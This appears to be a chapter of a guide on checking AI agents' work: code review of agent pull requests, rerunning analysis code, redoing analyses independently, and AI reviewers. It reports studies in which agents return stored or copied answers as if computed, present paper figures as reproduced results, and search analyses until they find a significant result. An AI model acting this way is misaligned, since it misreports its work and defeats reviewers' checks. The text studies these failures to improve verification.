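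The type of task may also matter. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for easy jobs that need little discussion, but they did not test this. They did find that, among people who used AI, those with no earlier code in the project got the least scrutiny. Nobody else responded to 87% of these newcomers' merged pull requests, and the average one merged in a little over four hours. Among contributors who did not use AI, newcomers' pull requests waited the longest.

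Duma and colleagues' data suggest that people take part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them. But among pull requests with any review, people did all the reviewing on 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A person can give such instructions without having read the code, though they can also be part of a careful review.

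### What developers say about their own reviews

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. The survey covered 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, and 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe people can't keep up with code review.

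Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Reviews had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45%.

Yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. When reviewing, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A reviewer working in either way could easily approve the shop's pull request, since its intent is sensible and the tests pass.

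Few of their organisations could tell whether such reviews are good enough, because only 22% track defects that reach users, while 30% track how much AI processing they use. And 47% have agents review their own code, which may repeat the original mistake.

Self-reports like these are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' records, because a developer who glances at a change and approves it could honestly report a manual review, while the records would show a silent approval. The two sources don't strictly conflict, since they cover different companies.

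### Maintainers who didn't ask for the work

A company that gives its developers agents gets the extra code and pays for the extra reviews. But in open-source software, a stranger can submit a change that the maintainers, often volunteers, have to review. If the contributor spends ten minutes instructing an agent and the maintainers spend five hours reviewing the code, the contributor has little reason to limit what they submit.

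The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of about 13,000 lines. Nobody had time to review a change that size, whether or not the code was good, and the maintainers found AI-written code more taxing to review than human code. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 65 hours. Even if the feature had been useful, accepting it would also have meant maintaining 13,000 lines that nobody on the project had written.

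Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes, which found that 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Disclosure alone does little to reduce the work, because the maintainers still have to read the code. Requiring a person to explain the change and answer questions should help more, since it moves some of the effort back to the contributor and discourages people who haven't read what they are submitting. A limit on size would have dealt with the OCaml case at once. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, projects that adopted explicit policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in reviews, but this may be because stricter projects are more likely to write a policy.

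Protecting maintainers' time can also shut out people who did the work properly. Another study they cite, by Afroz and colleagues, followed 294 projects and estimated that one-time contributors' pull requests were about 18% less likely to be merged than they would otherwise have been. Some of those pull requests were presumably careless, but maintainers who can't tell a careful newcomer from someone forwarding an agent's output may turn both away. In an earlier survey of people whose contributions had been rejected, about 30% said the experience discouraged them.

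Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey put more weight on how a newcomer takes part in the review than on their profile or past record. A maintainer can test this before reading any of the code by asking one question about the riskiest path, such as what happens if the payment company takes the money and then fails to reply. A newcomer who has thought about the change can answer in a sentence or two.

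## Rerunning the code behind a reported result

A reviewer checking a reported number rather than a code change can start by rerunning the code to see whether it produces that number. Agents now do much of this work quickly, but they sometimes return the expected number without computing it.

### How to rerun a result

Suppose an agent has analysed a shop's orders and reports that customers who received a discount code spent 12.4% more than those who didn't. It submits the order data and a script, `report.py`. The reviewer should:

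1. Rebuild the software environment on a clean machine, using the versions the author recorded.
2. Copy the package and delete every saved output from the copy, including tables, figures and intermediate files.
3. Run the whole analysis from the raw data.
4. Compare each reported number with the new output, using a tolerance chosen beforehand.
5. Write down every repair it took to make the code run.

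Deleting the saved outputs before rerunning the code exposes scripts that only read back stored numbers. Suppose the agent first got 12.4% and saved it in `results.csv`. It then removed some test orders from the data, which lowered the true figure to 9.1%, but it never updated the file. If `report.py` fills in the table from `results.csv`, it still prints 12.4% and the rerun appears to succeed. If the reviewer deletes the file first, the script either recalculates the figure and prints 9.1% or stops because the file is missing.

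Stored answers have even affected CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which an agent receives a research paper's code and data and has to rerun the code to answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined agents' logs and found that in 20 of the 45 tasks, an agent could easily get the answer from the supplied files instead of rerunning the code. In one task, it only had to count the rows marked TRUE in a data file. Fifteen tasks, including four of those 20, had other faults, such as a wrong answer key. The researchers removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added ten.

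Deleting saved outputs doesn't help if the agent can look up the result online. In one of the benchmark runs, broken links had left the data folder empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. A reviewer can prevent this by letting the agent download software but not browse the web.

### Tolerances and repairs

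If the code involves no randomness, the reviewer can round the new output to the same number of decimals as the reported number and require the two to be equal. A reported 12.4% then matches an output of 12.43% but not 12.46%. Xu and Yang (2026) used this rule in *Scaling Reproducibility* to check hundreds of political science papers.

The reviewer should compare each reported number with the output it is supposed to come from, not with everything the code prints. If a script prints 500 unrelated coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1, a wrong number in that range has about a 92% chance of matching at least one of them to two decimals.

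Random methods need a wider tolerance. When a first run didn't match, Nadgir and colleagues called for two more runs and a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, it is:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and is 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 12.1, 12.4 and 12.7, the mean is 12.4, s is 0.3 and the interval is about 10.9 to 13.9. A reported 13.5 would fall inside it, although it is well above all three results. Ten runs with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to about 11.7 to 13.1, and 13.5 would fall outside. A check based on three runs can therefore accept a reported value far from the rerun results, and the interval widens as the results vary more between runs. If the random seed was recorded, the reviewer can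 often use the rounding rule instead.

Most old code needs some repair before it runs. Nadgir and colleagues allowed changes to library versions, file paths and outdated commands, but not to the scientific logic. They told the agent to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error. Even permitted repairs can change a result. In one benchmark task, the answer depended on whether the script ran with Python 3.6 or with Python 3.12 and newer libraries, so it is worth recording even repairs that look harmless. Dong and colleagues note that PaperRepro, a system for checking social science papers, records its code changes.

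The most important repair to look for is a rewrite of the author's code. On the corrected benchmark, agents that fixed a specific fault got the right answer 95% of the time, while those that wrote their own code instead got it 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so harder tasks probably don't explain all of it. A rewrite also doesn't test the author's code, even if it gives the right number.

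### What a match proves

A match proves only that this code, with these data and repairs, produces the reported number. The code may still be wrong. If `report.py` counts refunded orders as sales, for example, it will give the same wrong figure on every run.

A match also doesn't prove that the paper describes the code correctly. In the conference audit by Dong and colleagues, one agent recalculated a table from a paper's datasets and got the published values. It then read the code that had generated those datasets and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

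A mismatch doesn't prove that the author made a mistake, either. Dong and colleagues cite a project that reproduced papers from the machine learning conference ICML. The project's organisers withdrew a claim that one paper's result was wrong after finding that they had compared running times in different units. Agents make similar mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failed benchmark runs and found that the most common cause was that the agent computed or chose the wrong quantity, which happened in 18 runs. In one of these, the agent calculated four scores and reported the wrong one.

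The agent's stated confidence does not help find these errors. Across repeated runs of five agents, it was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. It averaged only 32%, although 93% of the answers were correct.

### How much time an agent saves

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. Two or three evaluators worked separately on each paper, making 50 attempts in total. In 25 attempts they worked by hand, with ordinary web searches but no AI, and in the other 25 they used an agent running GPT-5.4. Each attempt had a three-hour limit.

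Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, so a rerun that takes two hours manually would take about 57 minutes with the agent. The time saved is probably larger, because five of the manual attempts reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent needed no help after an evaluator started it. In the other six, people gave hints, clarified the task or redirected the agent after an error. Evaluators thought the agent was useful for setting up the software in every session and for running the code in 23. The agent left 2 of the 114 obstacles it met completely unresolved, while people working by hand left 11 of 60 unresolved.

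These times cover whole sessions, including waiting. An evaluator whose agent needs no help can do something else while it runs, so the saving in working time could be greater. However, someone still has to read what the agent did, and people who rerun code by hand learn how it works, which may help them with later checks.

The experiment has several limitations:

- The five evaluators were authors of the study and knew when they were using an agent, which may have influenced how they worked.
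- All the papers had code in Python or R, freely available data and an expected computing time under 45 minutes. The machine learning papers had also won awards, so their code may have been better than average.
- The researchers measured time, not whether each attempt was correct. At least one attempt matched the reported value for eight of the ten machine learning papers. For one of the other two, no result matched, and for the last, nobody got a result.
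- The agent's instructions included the reported value, so it knew which number to reach.

### Hundreds of papers at a few minutes each

Xu and Yang automated more of the process. For each year from 2010 to 2025, they sampled eight papers from each of three leading political science journals. Their system downloads a paper's package, repairs common problems such as broken file paths, runs all the code and compares the output with the coefficients in the paper's main regression tables. A language model chooses the next step and interprets error messages, but ordinary programs do all the calculations.

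| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No package available | 109 |
| Restricted data | 24 |
| All coefficients matched | 237 |
| More than 80% matched, but not all | 2 |
| 50–80% matched | 9 |
| Fewer than 50% matched | 3 |
| Total | 384 |

When the data and code were available, every coefficient matched in 237 of 251 papers, or 94.4%. Ten of the 237 matched only after the system repaired errors in the papers' code. Counting those ten as failures would lower the share to 90.4%.

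The median paper that reached this stage took less than ten minutes, and the slowest took about an hour. These times don't include the work of building the system, which the researchers improved whenever a package failed in a new way.

One of their examples is a paper on vote buying in Colombia. The system matched 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients, and the other four depended on a survey file that was not in the public package. The run took less than four minutes, including some extra statistical tests. Listing the result for each coefficient is more useful than a single pass or fail, because the reviewer can see which numbers remain unchecked.

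Of the 147 papers that did not fully reproduce, 133 failed because of missing packages or restricted data, so better agents could do little about most of the failures. Journal rules seem to have helped much more. Xu and Yang weighted their sample to represent all empirical papers in the three journals, and estimate that the share that fully reproduced rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted data-sharing rules. Some journals also began rerunning authors' code before publication, so many of the later papers had already passed a similar check.

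The comparison leaves out figures and standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is. An effect of 0.18 is statistically significant with a standard error of 0.05 but not with one of 0.12, yet either would count as a match. People reviewed the failures, but a false match would not have prompted a review. A separate test on 67 older studies, whose main estimates people had already verified by hand, offers some reassurance. The system reproduced all 67 after the researchers supplied their own copies of twelve packages that were no longer online.

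### Agents that expect a match

Agents were recently much worse at this. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) gave agents 112 social science papers with their code and data, and asked them to rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The best system, built for the benchmark, chose the right rating for 36.6% of the papers. That was a 71% improvement on an existing system, CORE-Agent, which must have scored about 21.4%, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

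Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested newer agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, their benchmark of 221 questions about 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly and got every question right for 35.8% of the papers. Much of the difference came from old packages that had missing software or used file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, while Claude Code always gave one.

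These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 21.4%. REPRO-Bench included papers that reproduced badly, and agents had to judge how reproducible each paper was. Apart from ten questions about missing data, SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only results that people had reproduced exactly three times. CORE-Bench gives a closer comparison over time. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the benchmark's hardest level, and the best agent in 2026 scored 100% on the corrected version.

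The ten questions about missing data matter most to a reviewer, because the right answer is "No Data". Both agents got all ten right when they had only the code and data. The researchers then gave them the original paper as well. In a further test, they also instructed the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
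|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and the nudge | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The table gives the share of correct "No Data" answers over three runs of the ten questions, so each cell covers 30 answers. When the agents were wrong, they often copied a number from the paper and presented it as a reproduced result, which looks like a perfect match to a reviewer.

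The two agents were much worse at recognising that a result couldn't be reproduced when they were given both the paper and the nudge. The separate effect of the nudge is less clear, because Codex fell from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18 when the researchers added it, but Claude Code rose from 19 to 21. Most of Claude Code's decline came from seeing the paper. The test had only ten questions, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger one.

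The nudge also raised Codex's accuracy over all 221 questions, from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1% with the paper and the nudge, because Codex gave up less often. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the nudge made Codex worse at the questions that had no answer.

The safest approach is to keep the reported numbers away from the agent that reruns the code. The reviewer can ask "What does this code produce?" instead of saying "Confirm that the effect is 12.4%", and have a separate program compare the output with the reported number. If the agent needs the paper to understand the code, the reviewer can remove the results first. The reviewer should also tell the agent that "this can't be reproduced" is an acceptable answer. To test whether the agent will give that answer, the reviewer can delete a data file from a working package and see whether the agent reports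 the file missing or still returns a number.

Removing the paper's title and authors may help too. Both agents scored 100% on the social science part of CORE-Bench when they could see this information. Without it, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect the agents used it to retrieve or infer some of the answers.

### A conference audit that involved the authors

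Dong and colleagues designed their conference audit to draw on what authors know about their own code. They checked the 36 accepted papers at STAI-X 2026 before publication:

1. The authors filled in a checklist with one row for each figure or table of results in the main text.
2. An agent examined and ran the code, with a limit of 30 minutes for each figure or table.
3. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything.
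4. Human reviewers approved or rejected each request before it went to the authors.
5. The authors replied or revised their materials, and the agents checked the changes.
6. Human reviewers decided whether to close the issue. A paper with an open issue could not appear in the proceedings.

For each result, authors could state which command produces it, how long the command takes to run, what output to expect and how much that output may vary. They could also state whether others can get the data and whether the result is fully, partly or not at all reproducible. If it wasn't fully reproducible, they had to explain why.

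The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, including nine in a single paper. The other six involved missing data, faulty code or code that crashed. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers.

Every issue was eventually closed, but closing an issue didn't require reproducing the result. The agents recommended closing nine issues after successfully running the code, and six after confirming only that the missing code had been added. Human reviewers closed two more that the agents had recommended keeping open. In one of these, the agents had reported a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the code. The last three were closed after the authors explained further. Across the whole audit, limits on time or computing power prevented a full check of 68 of the 133 figures and tables.

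The agents' commands ran for 6.34 hours in the first round, or about three minutes per figure or table, not counting the time the agents spent reading and reasoning. When the researchers later repeated the first round on the ten papers with issues, a complete audit took a median of 40 minutes per paper. Checking the authors' revisions took a median of 22 minutes. People also had to fill in the checklists, approve requests, answer questions and compare every new plot with the original. Dong and colleagues give no total for those hours, so we can't tell how much work the agents saved overall.

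The researchers also tested the checklist by repeating the audits of the same 39 figures and tables, three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. The agents judged that the authors needed to act in 58% of cases with the answers and 72% without them. This could save authors unnecessary work, but nobody determined which set of judgements was more accurate. The agents were also inconsistent, flagging 22, 25 and 21 items for action in the three runs with the same completed checklists.

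Sometimes the authors' checklist answers led agents away from a problem. The agent that found the wrong threshold had a blank checklist. Three agents received the completed checklist, in which the authors said to build the table from saved results, and all three did so without rerunning the experiments. A conference could avoid this by first having an agent look for problems without the checklist, then using the authors' answers to decide which problems need a response.

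## Redoing an analysis independently

Rerunning the author's code repeats any mistakes in it, such as counting refunded orders as sales. Someone who redoes the analysis independently has to decide how to treat refunds, and may notice that the author decided wrongly.

A redo takes much longer than a rerun, so it makes most sense when an error would do a lot of harm and there is no oracle to detect it. It is also useful when a result depends on many small choices, such as which customers to leave out, because a reader can easily miss them. Like a rerun, it uses the same data, so it can't show that the data are false or that the result is a fluke.

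### How to redo an analysis

In the earlier shop example, an agent reported that customers who received a discount code spent 12.4% more than those who didn't. To redo that analysis, the reviewer should:

1. Get the question and the raw order records, without opening the author's code or cleaned data.
2. Write down the choices before calculating anything, including the dates covered, the treatment of refunds and duplicates, and how close the two results have to be.
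3. Write the code, run it and save the result.
4. Open the author's work and compare the two versions stage by stage, starting with the number of customers and orders.
5. Trace each difference to its cause, and decide whether it is an error or a defensible choice.

The reviewer often knows the reported number already. Reviewers who decide how to do the analysis before they start are less able to adjust it, even unconsciously, until it gives that number.

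Suppose the reviewer gets 7.1%. To find out why, they change their own version one choice at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Extra spending |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's analysis | 7.1% |
| Also counts refunded orders as sales | 10.9% |
| Also leaves out customers who bought nothing | 12.4% |

The last version matches the author's figure, so these two choices explain the whole gap. Counting refunds as sales is an error, because the shop gave that money back. Leaving out customers who bought nothing is defensible, because the figure then measures spending per buyer instead of per customer, but the author should state this in the report. If the author corrects only the refunds, the reported figure falls to 8.5%.

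The reviewer should compare the intermediate stages even if the final numbers match, because two errors can cancel out. A script that counts £500 of refunds as sales and omits £500 of real orders still gives the right total for gross sales.

### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have long checked trial results this way and call it independent double programming. Statisticians write a plan that fixes the analysis choices. One programmer follows the plan to turn the patient records into datasets and tables. A second does the same without looking at the first one's programs, and software compares the two outputs value by value. If any values differ, the programmers check the plan to find out which of them is wrong or whether the plan is unclear. They repeat the comparison until they have explained every difference.

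Regulators don't generally require a second programmer. ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, calls for reliable software and documented testing but leaves the method to the company. Companies commonly use double programming for the main results on benefit and safety, and check simple listings of patient data more lightly.

Double programming takes about as long as the original programming for the results it covers, because the second person writes nearly the same programs. If one version of the main tables takes 100 hours, two versions take about 200, plus the time to resolve differences. Companies accept this because programming is a small part of the cost of a trial and a wrong result could harm patients, so L is very large in the cost model. But both programmers work from the same plan, so if it defines an outcome badly, their results will match but be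 wrong.

### A paper extended in an hour and redone by hand

In January 2026 a researcher redid an analysis in which Claude Code had attempted to extend a 2020 paper about voting by mail, and published a detailed comparison, *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026). Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, co-wrote the 2020 paper. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had started mailing every voter a ballot at different times, which made it possible to estimate the effect of this change. The 2020 paper found that turnout rose by about two percentage points, with little effect on the parties' shares of the vote.

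Hall wanted to add the elections from 2020 to 2024. He explained his method in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* He first had the chatbot Claude write a detailed plan based on the old paper and its code. Claude Code then carried out the plan in stages, and Hall did little more than tell it to continue after each one. In under an hour, Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly, collected new data, ran the analysis and wrote a paper.

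Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the extension by hand. He loosely followed the same plan but collected his own data. In Not Another Politics Podcast's *The Future of Empirical Research in the Age of AI* (2026), he said he avoided looking at Claude Code's work first so that it wouldn't bias him. He then compared his dates for when counties adopted the policy, his election data and his final estimates with Claude Code's.

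Where both had collected the same election, their vote shares and turnout figures were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999. The main differences in the data were:

| Difference | Type |
|---|---|
| Claude Code recorded Imperial County as having adopted the policy by 2024. The county voted for it in July 2025. The other 29 adoption dates were right. | Error |
| Claude Code left out six races for governor or senator in Utah and Washington, or 204 county results. | Error |
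| Claude Code measured turnout only in presidential elections, so it had no turnout figures for 2022. | Departure from the original paper's definition |
| Straus added California's 2021 vote on recalling its governor (58 county results). | Choice |
| Claude Code counted Evan McMullin, an independent, as the Democrat in Utah's 2022 Senate race (29 county results). Straus left the race out. | Choice |

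Claude Code added 378 county results and Straus added 611. The differences in the table account for the whole gap of 233 (204 + 58 − 29).

Straus also noticed something that the plan had missed. The original paper treated a California county as mailing everyone a ballot once it adopted a law called the Voter's Choice Act. But the state required every county to mail ballots for the 2020 general election and later made this permanent. Claude Code kept using the old definition, so it treated some counties as if they weren't mailing ballots when they were. Straus ran the analysis with both definitions. The table shows some of the estimated effects, in percentage points:

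| Estimate | Original, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, old definition | Straus, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, with a curved trend for each county | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, no trends | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, with a straight trend for each county | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Claude Code's errors barely affected the main result, shown in the first row, but changing the definition raised Straus's estimate from 0.4 to 0.9. Two programmers working from the same plan, as in a clinical trial, could easily both have missed this. Straus found it because he looked into how the policy worked.

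The similar estimates are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that there wasn't much new data. Of the 2,376 observations in Claude Code's vote-share analysis, 1,998 came from the original dataset, so even fairly serious errors in the other 16% might not have changed the result much.

Claude Code did worse on the new analyses that the plan called for. It skipped a comparison of the effect before and after 2018, left out 2024 in a test that should have left out 2020, and dropped the county trends that the original paper relied on. In another analysis, its paper described a sample limited to counties that eventually adopted the policy, but the code included other counties too. Claude Code also kept poor records of how it had collected the data.

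When Straus ran the skipped comparison with a linear trend for each county, the effect on turnout was 2.3 points up to 2018 but only about 0.1 points afterwards. One possible reason is that, after 2020, the California counties without the Voter's Choice Act were also mailing everyone a ballot.

Straus and Hall concluded that Claude Code did a "remarkably good job" of extending the main results, and that a person might also have made the mistakes it made there. They considered its errors in the new analyses much more serious, and think that agents need expert oversight to produce accurate papers. Hall also told Grossmann that he had given other AI systems general instructions to check the work. None found the missing races or the wrong county date.

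On the podcast, Straus estimated that his own work took 10 or 20 hours, compared with one hour for Claude. If extending the paper by hand takes 10 to 20 hours, having an agent do it and then redoing it all takes 11 to 21. The researchers get a second version to compare, but they save no time. Hall disagrees. He said the agent and the audit together were much faster than working without the tool, and loosely guessed that the extension would otherwise have taken 100 hours. Straus started from a finished plan and didn't write a full paper, which could explain part of the gap, but both men's figures are rough recollections.

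### Redoing only part of the work

A reviewer who can't spend 10 or 20 hours can redo just the headline number, using the simplest method that answers the question. For the shop, that means adding up each group's spending after refunds, dividing by the number of customers in the group, and comparing the averages. This might take 15 minutes in a spreadsheet, and the result of 7.1% would show that the reported 12.4% needs explaining.

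A reviewer who checks only the main estimate can miss errors that have little effect on it. In the vote-by-mail paper, that reviewer would have seen 0.4 against Claude Code's 0.3 and probably accepted the work without learning that six races were missing.

A reviewer can also redo only the data construction, by building the dataset from the original sources, comparing it with the author's, and then running the author's analysis code on the new version. This would have suited the main part of the vote-by-mail paper, where Claude Code ran the regressions correctly but made mistakes in the data. It also suits work like the Duke predictors, where many of the errors were in the data.

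Checking a random sample of entries against their sources takes even less time, but a reviewer who checked ten of the 30 county dates would have had only a one-in-three chance of picking Imperial County. Sampling also can't reveal missing entries. To find those, the reviewer can list every race that should be in the data and count how many are there.

### Research that only specialists can judge

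Straus could redo the vote-by-mail paper fairly quickly because the method already existed. For more open-ended research, a reviewer may first have to work out what a good method would be. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions that people had already spent months on. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and had an agent try to answer each one. The agent had six days per question and $3,000 of model credits, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

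The agents completed all of the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings. A second attempt at one of the questions, with a different model and agent software, had similar problems.

The graders could judge the choice of data and experiments because they knew the questions well. A review still took them days, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers. They doubt that an ordinary conference reviewer could establish in a few hours whether such a finding is correct, new and useful. A reviewer without the graders' background would first have to acquire much of it, which could take longer than the six days the agent took.

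The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work. But the study gives an idea of how much knowledge a thorough check can require.

### How to interpret the comparison

A redo that gives the same answer as the original may contain the same error. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126. The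 failures overlapped because some cases were hard for many of the students.

Shared errors can make agreement much weaker evidence that a result is correct. Suppose the author and the reviewer are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.25% of the time, usually in different ways. If a third of each person's errors come from something that misleads both of them, such as a confusing website, both are wrong about 1.8% of the time, mostly in the same way.

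This nearly happened in the vote-by-mail audit. The state's website was confusing about Imperial County, and Straus at first recorded the same wrong date as Claude Code. He corrected it only after reading a press release. If he had stopped before then, all 30 dates would have matched and his careful redo would have missed the error.

Shared software can also make two versions agree. For part of the vote-share analysis, Straus and Claude Code both counted 1,998 observations, while the original paper reported 1,881. Straus thinks this is probably because statistical packages differ in how they treat groups with only one observation. He used the R package fixest, and Claude Code used pyfixest, which is modelled on it. The original paper used a different package. The estimates matched, so the difference was harmless, but a reviewer would get a more independent check by using different software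 and, where possible, different sources.

Disagreement can also mislead, because competent people often analyse the same data differently. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin to nearly three times the odds. The teams chose different statistical methods and adjusted for different factors, and many of those choices were reasonable.

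Analysts who make the same choices can still get different results if they use different software. Cunningham (2026), in *Claude Code 31*, compared six packages for a common method of estimating a policy's effect when places adopt it at different times. The packages gave different numbers for the same data and specifications.

If the reviewer's number differs from the author's, neither is necessarily wrong. The reviewer still has to find the cause of the difference, as in the shop example, and this can take longer than writing the second version. If the cause is a defensible choice, it may be most useful for the author to report both numbers.

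### Having an agent redo the analysis

An agent can write the second version much faster than a person can. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task using 48 economics and political science papers. The agents received each paper's data, a description of its methods and its tables with the numbers removed, but not the original code. In early trials where agents could see the results, they often copied them.

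The best of the seven combinations of model and agent software tested matched the sign of the original coefficients 91% of the time, and the worst 78%. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best combination, over 80% of the coefficients also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients the agents failed to produce. The best combination produced 81% of all coefficients, so about two thirds of the total fell within that interval.

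Other researchers had already rerun the code for all 48 papers and got the published results, so the mismatches don't mean that the code fails to produce those results. The most common cause was that the paper described its methods incompletely or incorrectly. For example, one paper's data used the number 200 for Democrats, but the paper didn't say so. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. A reviewer could settle this by asking the author one question.

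The agents' own errors were the second most common cause, and missing data accounted for a substantial share. An AI system with access to both versions of the code identified the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

An agent's redo is also only one of many possible results. Kohler and colleagues had two agents redo 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80% of the tables got about the same accuracy grade each time, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs of the same agent.

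Agents also vary in how much analysis they do. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave two agents the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had analysed in an earlier study. Over 20 runs, Claude Code produced between 14 and 107 estimates per run, and Codex between 2 and 58. A reviewer can have an agent redo an analysis several times and look at the spread of results. If the reported number falls far outside that spread, a person should find out why. Even if all the runs agree, they may share a mistake.

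### Agents that look for a good result

An agent that tries many analyses and reports the most impressive one can produce a false finding without any error in the code. A second agent that redoes the work the same way may then appear to confirm the false finding.

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 640 sessions, using data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents mostly refused when the researchers openly asked them to manufacture a significant result. But when the researchers asked for an upper bound on the plausible estimates and presented this as a responsible way to report uncertainty, the agents searched through many analyses and picked a favourable one.

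In another experiment, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. They asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", without hinting at a search. With an analysis chosen in advance, about 5% of the results should be statistically significant. The agents reported significant results between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time.

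Telling an agent not to search may not be enough. Hall tells Claude Code in his standing instructions that he doesn't care about statistical significance, but he told Grossmann that such instructions have real limits. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' tests, a model explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet it still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. It is safer to fix the analysis beforehand, as in step 2 of the redo procedure.

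If the agent has already chosen its analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that people can reset an agent and run it again. They run it on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the chosen analysis on each subsample to see how favourable its result is there. They then calculate λ, the selection multiplier:

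λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result is favourable) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If there is no real effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of t or less with probability t. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a p-value, given that the agent chose the analysis, is λ × t, where λ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples (those that give such a p-value) divided by the rate on all subsamples. If the agent chooses it on 60% of favourable subsamples and 30% of all subsamples, λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

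In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires many runs of the agent, and it assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable and that the original instructions did not depend on the data. It would not account for a person changing the instructions until a good result appeared.

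## Using another AI system as the checker

A second AI system can also check work by reading it and reporting what looks wrong. This takes minutes and doesn't require redoing the analysis. Many companies already have AI review most of their code changes. Whether AI review saves effort depends on how many defects the reviewer finds and how long people spend on its warnings.

### Setting up the review

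Suppose an AI reviewer receives the online shop's pull request "Retry payments after a timeout", which can charge a customer twice. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give the reviewer the specification, the change and the whole codebase, and let it run code.
2. Start it in a new session, without the author's conversation or explanations.
3. Require evidence for every finding.
4. Have several reviewers work separately, then combine their findings.
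5. Leave the decision to a person.

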